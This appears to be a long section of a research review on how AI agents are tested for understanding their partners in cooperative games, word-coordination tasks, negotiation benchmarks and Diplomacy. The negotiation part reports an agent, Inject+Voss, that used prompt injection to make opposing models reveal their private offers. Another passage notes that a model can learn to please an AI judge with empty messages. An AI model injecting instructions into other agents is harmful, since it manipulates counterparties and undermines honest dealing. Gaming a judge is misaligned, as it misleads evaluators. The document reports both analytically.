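In the kitchen that required cooperation, reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81. The kitchen's design almost guarantees this. All four agents earned about five points per hand-over, as one would expect if every soup needs the same few hand-overs, so counting hand-overs there adds little information beyond the score.

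Where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and teams earned between 23 and 54 points per hand-over, so most of the soup must have come from two cooks working separately. In this kitchen, two copies of the COLE agent earned the same score as two copies of the HSP agent, 120 points, even though the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive hand-overs and the HSP pair made only 1.8.

The researchers also counted how often a player created an opening, meaning something the other could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter, and how often the other ignored it. When cooperation was optional, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of people's openings. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to cooperate, but a person may put an onion down just to free their hands. The agents ignored 37% to 41% of openings even when cooperation was required, so some of these cases probably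 aren't refusals.

A scripted partner removes most of this doubt. In the optional kitchen, the researchers paired each agent with a program that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE ignored 89% of its partner's openings and MEP ignored 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them, and their teams earned no points in 50 runs. The partner did the same thing throughout, so an agent that adapts to its partner had plenty of opportunity to notice.

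Low reliance doesn't always mean a team is playing badly, though. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive hand-overs. These hand-overs increased while the task reward stayed about the same. They present this as more cooperation with no loss of reward, but it also means the extra cooperation didn't help the team serve more soup.

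High reliance doesn't prove understanding either. The scripted partner ignores whoever it works with, but it would still get an excellent interdependence score if paired with a cook who uses its onions. The measure is more useful for detecting an agent that ignores its partner than for showing that an agent understands one. These agents also aren't language models, so their failures are weak evidence of how today's chatbots would do in the same kitchen.

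### Switching a theory-of-mind module on and off

Changing only how much an agent reasons about its partner tests more directly whether understanding the partner improves the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) with 68 people, who made burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

The players had to fill a stream of orders for three kinds of burger before each order expired. A burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed order lost 10. The burgers shared ingredients, so when one player picked up bread, the other couldn't tell which burger it was for. The kitchen was narrow enough for the players to block each other.

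The agent's theory-of-mind module ran every 75 time steps in a 500-step game. It prompted the language model with the game history to produce a short description of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt. One description was that the person seemed to start with the most urgent orders and prepare bread first, and might not follow the agent's suggestions. The agent used this description to choose its actions and messages. Each person played both with and without the module.

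The researchers also divided people into four groups by who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the person, only the agent, or neither. People chose from 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for lettuce, and the agent wrote sentences of fewer than ten words.

The module had no significant effect on the team's score, but people reported understanding the agent better and feeling better understood when the module was on. Messages in both directions lowered the score, and most participants thought talking added to their workload. They judged the agent more by what it did than by what it said, and tended to believe it understood them when its actions fitted theirs.

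Theory of mind may still help teams despite this result. Both players could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did, so neither had a false belief about where the beef was. The main thing left to infer was what the other player intended to do next. Even with the module off, the agent's other parts received a record of the person's actions, so the experiment compared an agent that had an explicit summary of its partner with one that didn't. Fixed rules also handled much of the agent's moment-to-moment behaviour, which left less for the module to change.

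### Feeling understood and being understood

An agent understands a person if it has the right idea of what they know and want, and acts accordingly. The person feels understood if they believe the agent does this. Maria may well feel understood when her assistant wishes her luck with the budget, until she opens the team folder. If the assistant had put the file back before she looked, without telling her, it would have understood her, but she might never have noticed.

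Zhang and colleagues' participants were responding to a real difference between two agents, so their feeling of being understood had some basis. But that doesn't show that the module described them accurately. An agent that keeps out of people's way could produce the same feeling with only a very rough idea of what they are doing.

Developers can also train an agent to produce this feeling. In a study from *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search a simulated house for objects. The first had no special training. The second was trained with rewards for completing the task. The third was also rewarded at each step for sending messages and for behaviour that a language-model judge considered helpful, trustworthy and empathetic.

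Both trained versions completed the tasks in significantly fewer steps than the original. But people rated the third version much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the second as efficient but cold. Again, people felt very differently about versions that got similar results, though with 15 people, small differences in speed could easily have gone unnoticed.

The third version may have learned to pay more attention to its partner or to sound encouraging, and the ratings are consistent with either. The researchers warn about the second possibility, since a model can learn to satisfy the judge with messages that contain little information. They also found that models trained only for efficiency gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone. A team score can therefore reward an agent for ignoring its partner, as in the kitchen where one cook could do everything.

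### When the person does the understanding

A good team score may also depend on how well the person understands the agent. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved problems alone or with a language model. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23.

To separate people's abilities from the difficulty of the problems, they used *item response theory*, a statistical method common in exam design. In its simplest form, the chance that somebody solves a problem depends on the gap between their ability and its difficulty:

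P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The data favoured two separate abilities over a single one, so the best solo problem solvers are not necessarily the best at working with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to other people's perspectives did better with AI, but not alone.

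The theory of mind in this result is the person's. Someone who realises that a model lacks information about what they have already tried will supply it, and probably get a better answer. They work out what their partner knows, which Maria's assistant failed to do for her. A tester who saw only the joint result might credit the model with the user's understanding.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that successful users did more than hand the problems over to the model. If people only delegated, skill at working with AI should follow a different pattern on problems the AI could solve alone than on problems it couldn't. But people's results on the two kinds of problem were closely correlated (0.80). The paper also reports that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero gained nothing from the AI, though that estimate is very uncertain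 and the data would also fit a considerable benefit or harm.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person does better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, where the two together do better than either could alone. It cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gains of 29 and 23 points over working alone show augmentation, but showing synergy would also require comparing the pair with the model alone.

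### Agreeing with a partner one has never met

Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, tried to measure understanding without a joint task. They adapted the party game *Wavelength*, in which players place an idea on a scale between two opposites, such as "beach" between "calm" and "crowded". The study included 241 people and 200 characters played by a language model, each with an invented life history. The main results come from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

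Each person and character placed the ideas separately. The researchers then scored every pair on how close their answers were, with the two ends of the scale at 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − |person's placement − character's placement|

The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) is the average similarity over six ideas. It was 0.667 when the researchers paired each person with the character closest to them in personality, compared with an average of 0.651 over all characters. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

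Both figures are also close to what chance would produce. Two pointers placed at random along a scale are a third of its length apart on average, which gives a similarity of 0.667, the same as the matched pairs. A character that always pointed to the middle would average 0.75 with a person who placed ideas at random. The index therefore tends to give higher scores to answers near the middle, which may explain why people's confidence was the strongest predictor of their scores. More confident people tended to give more extreme answers and had lower scores.

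Li and colleagues measured similarity of judgment, so even a high score wouldn't show understanding as this report uses the word. The people and the characters never interact or learn anything about each other. People had to guess where a like-minded peer would put the pointer, while the characters answered for themselves. Two strangers who both love parties will agree about them, but a friend who hates parties may know much better how Maria feels about one. Similar judgment may make working together easier without either side understanding the other.

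### Changing only what the partner knows

A better test of understanding keeps the task the same and changes what the partner knows. If the right move changes too, an agent can't always succeed with one fixed habit. Rocca and colleagues do this in a word game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. The name refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out to both of them.

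In one game, the first player is a tailor and the second a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", in random order, and win if they choose the same one. The researchers vary which players know the other's profession and always tell each player what the other knows.

If both players know, "stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both jobs. "Fabric" and "scalpel" each fit only one, so the players would have no way to decide between them.

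If only the tailor knows, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon doesn't know the other player is a tailor and so has no reason to pick "fabric" or "stitches".

If neither knows the other's profession, a word linked to one's own job is a poor choice, and each is expected to pick the ordinary word, "bicycle".

| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
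|---|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | nearly always | less than half the time |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | nearly always | 20–30% |
| Neither | bicycle | struggled unless told to consider what the other player knows | 10–30% with that instruction, almost never without it |

A model that always looked for the word the two professions share would do well in the first condition and fail in the other two, so it would look like a good partner to a tester who ran only the first. The researchers found this kind of shortcut in some of the written reasoning, where models won by comparing the meanings of the words without considering the other player's knowledge. Models that did worse overall used the shortcut more often.

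When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common mistake was choosing a word from their own job, as though the other player would think of it too. Sometimes the players' reasoning correctly described what both of them knew, but they still chose different words. This is the familiar gap between prediction and response, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose.

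Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, so it may have had an advantage in recognising the intended shared word. With ten scenarios and three ways of wording the instructions, each model played only 30 games per condition. The last condition's expected answer is also debatable. A surgeon who sees "fabric" in the list might guess that the other player is a tailor and choose "stitches". No people have played the game yet, so nobody knows how often they would choose "bicycle".

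Both players in every game were copies of the same model so, as in Carroll's kitchen, they could succeed because they think alike. The three conditions limit this problem, since a shared habit would have to produce three different answers, but they don't eliminate it. A model that coordinates well with its copy may not coordinate well with a person, who might associate "stitches" with football injuries or knitting.

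Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, instead vary what the partner wants. In their game, a simulated partner tries to reach a gem behind locked doors and gives the agent instructions, some incomplete or ambiguous. In one scenario, the partner walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem is also behind a yellow door, so a good assistant brings both keys.

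Agents based on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, given seven worked examples, did about as well on the 20 scenarios as 52 people who played the assistant's role after seeing only two. The researchers give separate scores for identifying the partner's goal and for acting well, so they can tell a misunderstanding from a bad plan. But the partner's instructions are fixed, and real partners usually say more when an assistant looks puzzled.

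### What newer benchmarks measure about the partner

Recent benchmarks use more realistic work or more varied partners, but they don't all test whether the agent understands its partner.

Besides its small user study, *CollabBench* runs hundreds of games with users simulated by a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The model plays partners with different personalities, such as an anxious one who hesitates and sends many messages. The agents work with these partners in a cooking game and in the house-searching game, where each player sees only part of the surroundings. DeepSeek also judges how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent was, so the benchmark measures how well the agent suits DeepSeek's portrayal of a personality, as rated by DeepSeek itself. The partner's knowledge changes during the games, but the researchers don't vary it separately, so a good score isn't evidence that the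 agent tracked what its partner knew.

One comparison comes close to isolating the value of knowing one's partner. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 its partner's true profile and the scoring principles. In the cooking game, when GPT-5.2 played the first cook, its empathy score rose from 2.27 to 3.47, but the game score rose only from 135 to 143. When it played the second cook, its empathy score rose from 2.52 to 3.46, but the game score fell slightly. Knowing about its partner may have helped GPT-5.2 treat the partner better, but the model also knew from the scoring principles what the judge was looking for.

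*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals from 40 occupations doing their own work, mainly with Anthropic's Claude. Of the 692 pieces of AI output that the study labelled, people used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. An architect, for example, liked how Claude had divided up a floor plan but rebuilt the lobby and storage areas in separate design software, where Claude couldn't see the changes.

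These labels measure reliance on the AI, which can't be measured from a finished floor plan. But they don't show how well Claude understood the architect, because a person may use a generic answer unchanged if it is good enough, or modify an excellent one because they changed their mind.

The benchmark tests other models as observers. They watch the recording up to the moment the AI delivers its output, then predict whether the person will adopt, modify or reject it. Hayati and colleagues score these predictions with an average that gives all three outcomes equal weight, so a model that always predicts "adopt" gets only 0.27 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.39, Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra got 0.51, although GPT-6 Astra was given only about half of the cases. Gemini predicted "adopt" for 71% of the outputs that people rejected.

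The models also estimated how satisfied people were with the collaboration at each step. Professionals mostly gave ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, and always guessing the most common rating produced a smaller average error than any model did. GPT-6 Astra was best at distinguishing more satisfied people from less satisfied ones, with a correlation of 0.38. Reading a person's reaction from a recording of their work therefore remains difficult even for current frontier models.

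Hayati and colleagues suggest that an agent could use such forecasts to ask a question before delivering something its partner is likely to reject. Testing whether this helps would require live interaction.

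## Negotiation: what a good deal shows about understanding the other side

The players in most of the collaborative tasks shared a goal, so they had no reason to hide anything from each other. Negotiators usually both want a deal, but each also wants terms that favor them, so they may not reveal what matters most to them.

Bargaining is a useful test of whether an agent understands the other side. When two people divide several things, both can often do well if each gives up what they care less about. Negotiation researchers call this exchange *logrolling*, and to find it, at least one person has to learn the other's priorities. Researchers call negotiations that allow such exchanges *integrative*. In a *distributive* negotiation, such as haggling over a price, whatever one side gains the other loses.

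Testers use four main measures. *Own gain* is how much the deal is worth to the agent, or to the user it represents. *Joint gain* is the deal's total value to both sides. The *rate of agreement* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. *Accuracy about priorities* is how often the agent correctly says what the other side values most and least. Testers can calculate the first three from the outcomes of the negotiations, but they have to question the agent to measure the fourth.

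### Dividing food and water

Suppose an agent and its partner have four units of food and four of water to divide. The agent values food at 5 a unit and water at 1, while the partner values food at 1 and water at 5. An even split gives each of them 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12. If the agent takes all the food and the partner takes all the water, each gets 4 × 5 = 20, so the joint gain rises from 24 to 40.

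One agent, the asker, finds this deal by asking what the partner needs. Another, the demander, opens every negotiation by demanding all the food. The partner happily agrees, so the demander also gets 20 without knowing what the partner wanted. Own gain, joint gain and the rate of agreement are the same for both agents.

If the partner has the same priorities as the agent, the demander's proposal is worth only 4 to the partner, compared with 12 from an even split, so the partner will probably refuse. A failed negotiation counts as zero in the table. The asker learns that they both want food and proposes an even split.

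| Partner | Asker's own gain | Demander's own gain | Joint gain, asker | Joint gain, demander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite priorities | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Same priorities, refuses less than an even split | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Same priorities, accepts anything | 12 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

Changing the partner is the only way to distinguish the two agents, and it works only if the new partner is willing to say no. With a partner who accepts anything, the demander looks like the better negotiator. Joint gain doesn't distinguish them either, because when both sides have the same values, every division of the supplies is worth 24 in total.

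### Reading other people's negotiations

A tester can measure how accurately an agent judges people's priorities without having it negotiate. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 395 recorded dialogues in which two people played campsite neighbours dividing food, water and firewood. After each round, a language model had to say how each person ranked the three items and how each thought the other ranked them. It also had to identify what the speakers were trying to do, such as build rapport or discover a preference.

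The June 2023 version of GPT-4, reasoning step by step, identified a person's whole ranking correctly 63% of the time and that person's belief about the other's ranking 58% of the time. Three graduate students scored 91% on both. When answers had to be right in every round of a dialogue, GPT-4 fell to 18% and 14%, while the students scored 75%. GPT-4 is now far out of date, but the test's design is still useful.

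GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Without step-by-step reasoning, it identified 63% of people's rankings when the researchers asked for the highest, middle and lowest priority together in one prompt, 40% when they asked three separate questions, and 20% when they asked for a single ranked list. With separate questions, it sometimes named water as the highest priority and food as the lowest, then replied that it had no information about the middle one. Only firewood was left, so the error came more from failing to eliminate options than from misunderstanding the campers.

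The answer key can also be wrong about what people want, because it records what trained readers concluded from the conversation so far, not the ranking each person in the recordings was assigned. If a camper's bluff convinces the readers, the key will list it as the camper's real preference. In one dialogue, a camper says they really need food, then in the next round offers to settle for one unit of food and all the firewood. The key changes that camper's top priority from food to firewood, although the assigned ranking stayed the same.

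In the same dialogue, what each camper believes about the other always matches what the other appears to want. A model could therefore answer the belief questions by repeating its answers about wants. This shortcut would fail on the false-belief stories, which require a model to account for mistaken beliefs.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is passive, and that an active one would have the model negotiate. A model reading these dialogues benefits from questions the campers have already asked. An agent that only makes demands in its own negotiations might therefore read the dialogues as accurately as one that asks questions.

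### A tournament of negotiating agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in which AI agents bargained with one another. The agents followed instructions written by 278 participants from more than 40 countries, and conducted 180,098 negotiations across all rounds. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the competition took place in February 2025 and OpenAI provided access to the models.

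In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The two contract negotiations were integrative, meaning both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, so no agent could rank first just by drawing easy opponents.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth*, which covers friendliness and empathy, and for *dominance*, which covers firmness and insistence on one's own interests. The researchers then fitted this equation to outcomes such as points earned:

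outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

β₁ is the difference in outcome associated with one more point of warmth at the same level of dominance, and β₂ is the difference associated with one more point of dominance at the same level of warmth.

Across all negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' study, warmer agents earned more for themselves and produced more joint gain. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents, and their advantage in joint gain was no longer significant. Dominant agents did better in the deals they made. Warm agents had the higher overall average because they reached more deals. For example, a hypothetical agent that earns 15 points per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations averages 13.5 points per negotiation, while one that earns 18 points per deal but reaches a deal in only 60% averages 10.8.

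Warm agents also asked more questions, so they may have learned more about the other side. But if they had used the answers to trade by priorities, their rental and job contracts should have had a higher joint gain than other agents' did. The results fit better with warmth keeping the other agent in the negotiation. However, the comparison may understate the warm agents' skill at trading, because they may have closed difficult negotiations that colder agents would have abandoned, and those deals would lower their average joint gain.

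An agent called Inject+Voss used *prompt injection*, sending text that the other language model treats as an instruction, to get opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It was among the best agents at claiming value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction.

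If a tester had asked Inject+Voss what its opponents would accept, it would probably have answered very accurately, because it had used a trick to get them to reveal this. The trick wouldn't work in the same way on a person. An agent can therefore also be accurate about the other side without understanding it.

The agent that earned the most points in the integrative negotiations had instructions to reason at length before bargaining, including about the other side's likely priorities. It was in the top 1% for joint gain, and its opponents were the second most satisfied in the competition. It is the tournament's best candidate for an agent that won by understanding its partners. But its instructions also covered setting price limits, comparing strategies and hiding its reasoning, and the researchers didn't test it without the part about the other side. Removing that part, as Zhang and colleagues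 did with their burger-making agent, would show how much it contributed.

All the opponents were AI agents, and AI agents also judged satisfaction. In a separate check, the AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings, so they are only a rough guide to how a person would have felt.

### Negotiating for a user

An office assistant would often negotiate on a user's behalf. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests this with two kinds of task. In one, the agent receives a meeting request and has information on how much its user likes each time slot. In the other, it buys a product for a user who has set a maximum price.

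The benchmark scores the outcome by how much of the available value the agent secured for its user. For a purchase, this works out as:

outcome score = (buyer's maximum − price paid) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $90 scores 0.25. A second score, *due diligence*, compares each of the agent's choices with what a fixed, sensible procedure would do at that point. The procedure gathers information, opens with a proposal that favours the user and concedes only when better options have run out. This score is meant to detect an agent that got a good deal by luck, for example by accepting a generous first offer.

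The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The other side was always Gemini 3 Flash, which made the first proposal, and negotiations lasted at most ten rounds. The agents nearly always booked the meeting or bought the product. But in the purchases, all four models scored at or near zero, meaning their users paid close to the most they were willing to pay. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on both outcome and diligence in 95% of purchases. The other three bargained diligently but still got a poor price in about 90% of purchases.

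The agents did better on calendar tasks, though their average outcome was still below the midpoint. Gemini 3 Flash combined a good outcome with a diligent process in 90% of these tasks, but an outcome score of 0.5 counts as good, so a meeting halfway between the two sides' favourite slots would qualify. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 for calendars and 0.12 for purchases, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

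These scores are useful for deciding whether to let an agent shop for someone, but they give little evidence of whether it understands the other side. Microsoft Research made the two sides' interests exactly opposed, so the slot the user likes best is the one the other side likes least, and the two sides can't trade concessions in a way that benefits both. Much like the demander, an agent that always pushes for its user's favourite slot and gives ground slowly could score well on both measures without learning anything about its partner.

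### Anchors, patience and partners who give in

Gemini 3 Flash played both buyer and seller in the purchases. The seller got almost all of the available value, and the buyer got almost none. The two copies had somewhat different settings, but the buyer was allowed more reasoning, so the seller had no advantage in ability and its better result must have come largely from its role.

*Anchoring* is one possible reason. A first offer tends to pull the final price towards itself, and the seller always opened with a price above the buyer's maximum. The buyers may also have been too eager to close a deal. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because the buyer never goes first. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is better suited to this problem. Across 2,160 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier, it varies who makes the first proposal, whether the buyer's privately known demand is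 high or low, and how patient each side is. Each of nine models plays all 16 combinations 15 times.

Patience affects own gain because the side that loses less from waiting can hold out for more. The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked this out in 1982 for two rational players who take turns to propose how to divide a sum and who know each other's costs of delay. If the first player's share keeps a fraction δ₁ of its value after each round of delay and the second player's keeps δ₂, then:

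first player's share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both players lose 20% of the value each round, the first player gets 56%. If the first player loses only 5% and the second still loses 20%, the first player's share rises to 83%. An AI agent that can keep writing messages all day may have a similar advantage over a person who wants to go home, even if it knows nothing else about them.

A tough negotiator also does better when the partner has no good alternative to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, told Walsh that someone with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold or disrespectful. In the food-and-water example, a partner who expects to get nothing without a deal might accept the demander's offer of 4.

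Language models are often agreeable bargaining partners too. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, had people, language models and agents based on Bayesian statistics play the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar totals, but Qian and colleagues found that people made strategic concessions motivated by fairness, while the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. In an earlier Microsoft Research simulation of a marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

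If a tester uses such a model as the partner, the agent that makes demands will do well. The same risk arises whenever an overly agreeable simulated user replaces a person.

Training can also increase an agent's own gain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models on several bargaining games, including versions of Microsoft's calendar and purchase tasks. It lists anchoring and the timing of concessions among the skills effective negotiation requires. A model could learn to open high and concede slowly with everyone, so a better price after such training wouldn't show that it had learned to understand its partner. Testers could check by also pairing it with partners for whom that approach fails.

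### Did Cicero talk its way to victory?

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players control European powers and compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all move at once. Players can break their promises, but they usually need allies to make progress.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI agent that plays the full game of Diplomacy in English. Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games and sent 5,277 messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

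Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chooses its own best move given those predictions. Before it writes to another player, it considers moves that the player is likely to make or would benefit from, and picks the one that suits Cicero best. A language model trained on messages from past games then writes a message that fits both that move and Cicero's own, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or strategically poor. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

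Cicero does more than make a fixed demand, since its plans depend on what it predicts each player will do. Bakhtin and colleagues say it infers players' beliefs and intentions, although they use "intent" to mean a set of planned moves. But Cicero could also win through better tactics on the board alone.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. Depending on the game, the three sent Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

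Real messages made little difference. With messages about moves, the most effective kind, Cicero gained 0.2 more supply centres than with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, a middling power, added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero choose their moves in the same way, so they may be able to predict each other without talking. Messages might therefore help more when the other players are people.

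In another 24 games, people took two to four of the seven seats and Cicero took the rest. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so a player no better than the people would have won about 14. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did, whichever of the seven powers it played.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before anyone talked. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. An ordinary transcript doesn't record that plan. The measure can be wrong because the player may have changed plans for another reason, or because the software used to detect suggestions may have made a mistake. In a check, 81% of the cases the software detected were correct.

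Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and hasn't mastered communication. The evidence that it relies on strategy is good. A tester who inferred persuasive skill from Cicero's victories would have been wrong.

The lower persuasion rate is harder to interpret as a failure to understand people, since some players may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. The players knew that an AI was taking part and got better at spotting it as the game went on. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet the software detected broken promises in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of these detections were correct,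 so the rates are rough, but they give no sign that Cicero deserved the extra suspicion.

Cicero's way of choosing suggestions may also have lowered its score. It tends to suggest moves that the other player is already likely to make, and a suggestion that matches the player's original plan can't count as persuasion. The better Cicero predicts someone's plan, the more often its suggestions could match it.

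## Transcripts, simulated users and live people: how far their verdicts agree

Most testers have the resources to collect only one kind of evidence about an agent, so they need to know how often different kinds lead to different conclusions, as Cicero's victories and its persuasion rate did. A few researchers have checked this by collecting several kinds of evidence on the same agents or conversations.

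### Do better story scores make a better partner?

If story tests measure something useful in conversation, raising a model's story score should also make it a better partner. Gong and colleagues took four published methods for raising story scores and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

Two of the methods change only the prompt. With *foresee and reflect*, the model thinks about what might come next before it replies. With *perspective-taking*, it first works out what the other person knows and wants. The other two methods train the model further on theory-of-mind stories, either by showing it correct answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) or by rewarding it for reaching them (*reinforcement learning*). The researchers couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, which left seven modified models.

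The modified models then held conversations in nine kinds of task. Five came from ChatBench, which Chang, Anderson and Hofman introduced in 2025. It turns exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations, and scores the final answer that the user and the model reach together. The other four were writing code, editing documents, mental health counselling and emotional support. Simulated users stood in for people in these benchmarks. In a separate study, 100 people discussed a personal problem with the models and ranked the replies.

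The table gives the overall ChatBench score, the overall rating for counselling and the average rank that people gave each version. A lower rank is better, and random ranking would give an average of 2.5 for the GPT-4o versions and 3.0 for the Llama versions.

| Version | ChatBench | Counselling | People's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 83.2% | 7.37 | 2.53 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.4% | 7.58 | 2.48 |
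| Perspective-taking | 82.6% | 7.58 | 2.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.3% | 7.40 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 71.4% | 7.37 | 3.09 |
| Foresee and reflect | 71.0% | 7.39 | 2.97 |
| Perspective-taking | 69.9% | 7.49 | 2.88 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.6% | 7.36 | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 7.38 | 3.08 |

No method produced a statistically significant gain on the exam questions, the code or the documents. Supervised fine-tuning significantly lowered Llama's physics score, by 6.6 points. But testing seven modified models on five subjects made 35 comparisons, so chance alone would produce one or two such losses.

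Counselling ratings did improve, most clearly for GPT-4o with either of the two prompts, but the gains were only about 0.2 points. After Llama was retrained with reinforcement learning, its rating for ethical conduct fell by 0.35 points in counselling and 0.40 in emotional support.

People showed no reliable preference. Gong and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's W*, which shows how far a group agrees on a ranking. If m people rank k versions:

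W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each version's rank total and the average total. W is 0 if all versions have the same total and 1 if everyone ranks them in the same order. It was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. With 50 people in each group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a W of 0.10, so it could have missed a weaker preference.

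Gong and colleagues think the differences were mostly too subtle for people to notice. But W would also be low if people noticed the differences and disagreed about what they wanted, and participants' comments suggest that many did. Some liked sympathy before advice, while others wanted a short list of things to do. Some also complained that the models "just jump into solutions" without asking questions, which is how o3 lost many of its games against the bot in MindGames.

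Another limitation of the study is that participants compared single replies to a shared conversation, so no version had to manage a conversation by itself. After each round, the reply that the participant ranked highest became part of the conversation, and all the versions continued from there. If a version asked a question whose answer would have helped two turns later, it got no credit for that unless its reply won the round.

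These results are weaker evidence against story tests than they first appear, because most of the methods barely improved story scores either. On the harder of two story tests, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama's from 34% to 38–39%. On the other test, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. The prompts also differed between stories and conversations. The original perspective-taking method removes from a story everything the character didn't witness, while the conversation version tells the model to consider the user's level of knowledge and likely goal.

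The most informative case is the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, whose score on the easier story test rose from 61% to 81% while its conversations got no better. The training may only have taught Llama how to answer this type of question, so the result doesn't show whether a model that truly understood people better would be a better partner. Both base models date from 2024. People tested only the emotional conversations, so the results for goal-directed tasks depend on how well simulated users stand in for people.

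### The view from inside the conversation

A person who reads a transcript sees what the user wrote but not what the user hoped to get. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' own satisfaction ratings for conversational searches with the ratings of outsiders who read the conversations. In about a third of the conversations, the user agreed with the minority of outside raters. Adding more raters wouldn't solve this, because a majority vote corrects individual mistakes but can't supply information that all the raters lack.

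Outside annotators can also mistake politeness for enjoyment. In a study of people talking to a robot, *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), annotators' ratings of enjoyment matched those of many participants but were far off for some. One participant seemed to forgive the robot's mistakes, laughed them off and carried on. The annotators took this as enjoyment, but the participant had enjoyed the conversation less than they thought. *Online vs Offline* (2024), which compares participants' and outside annotators' ratings of social chatbots, cites a 2023 study by Komatani and colleagues that also found significant differences between the two groups.

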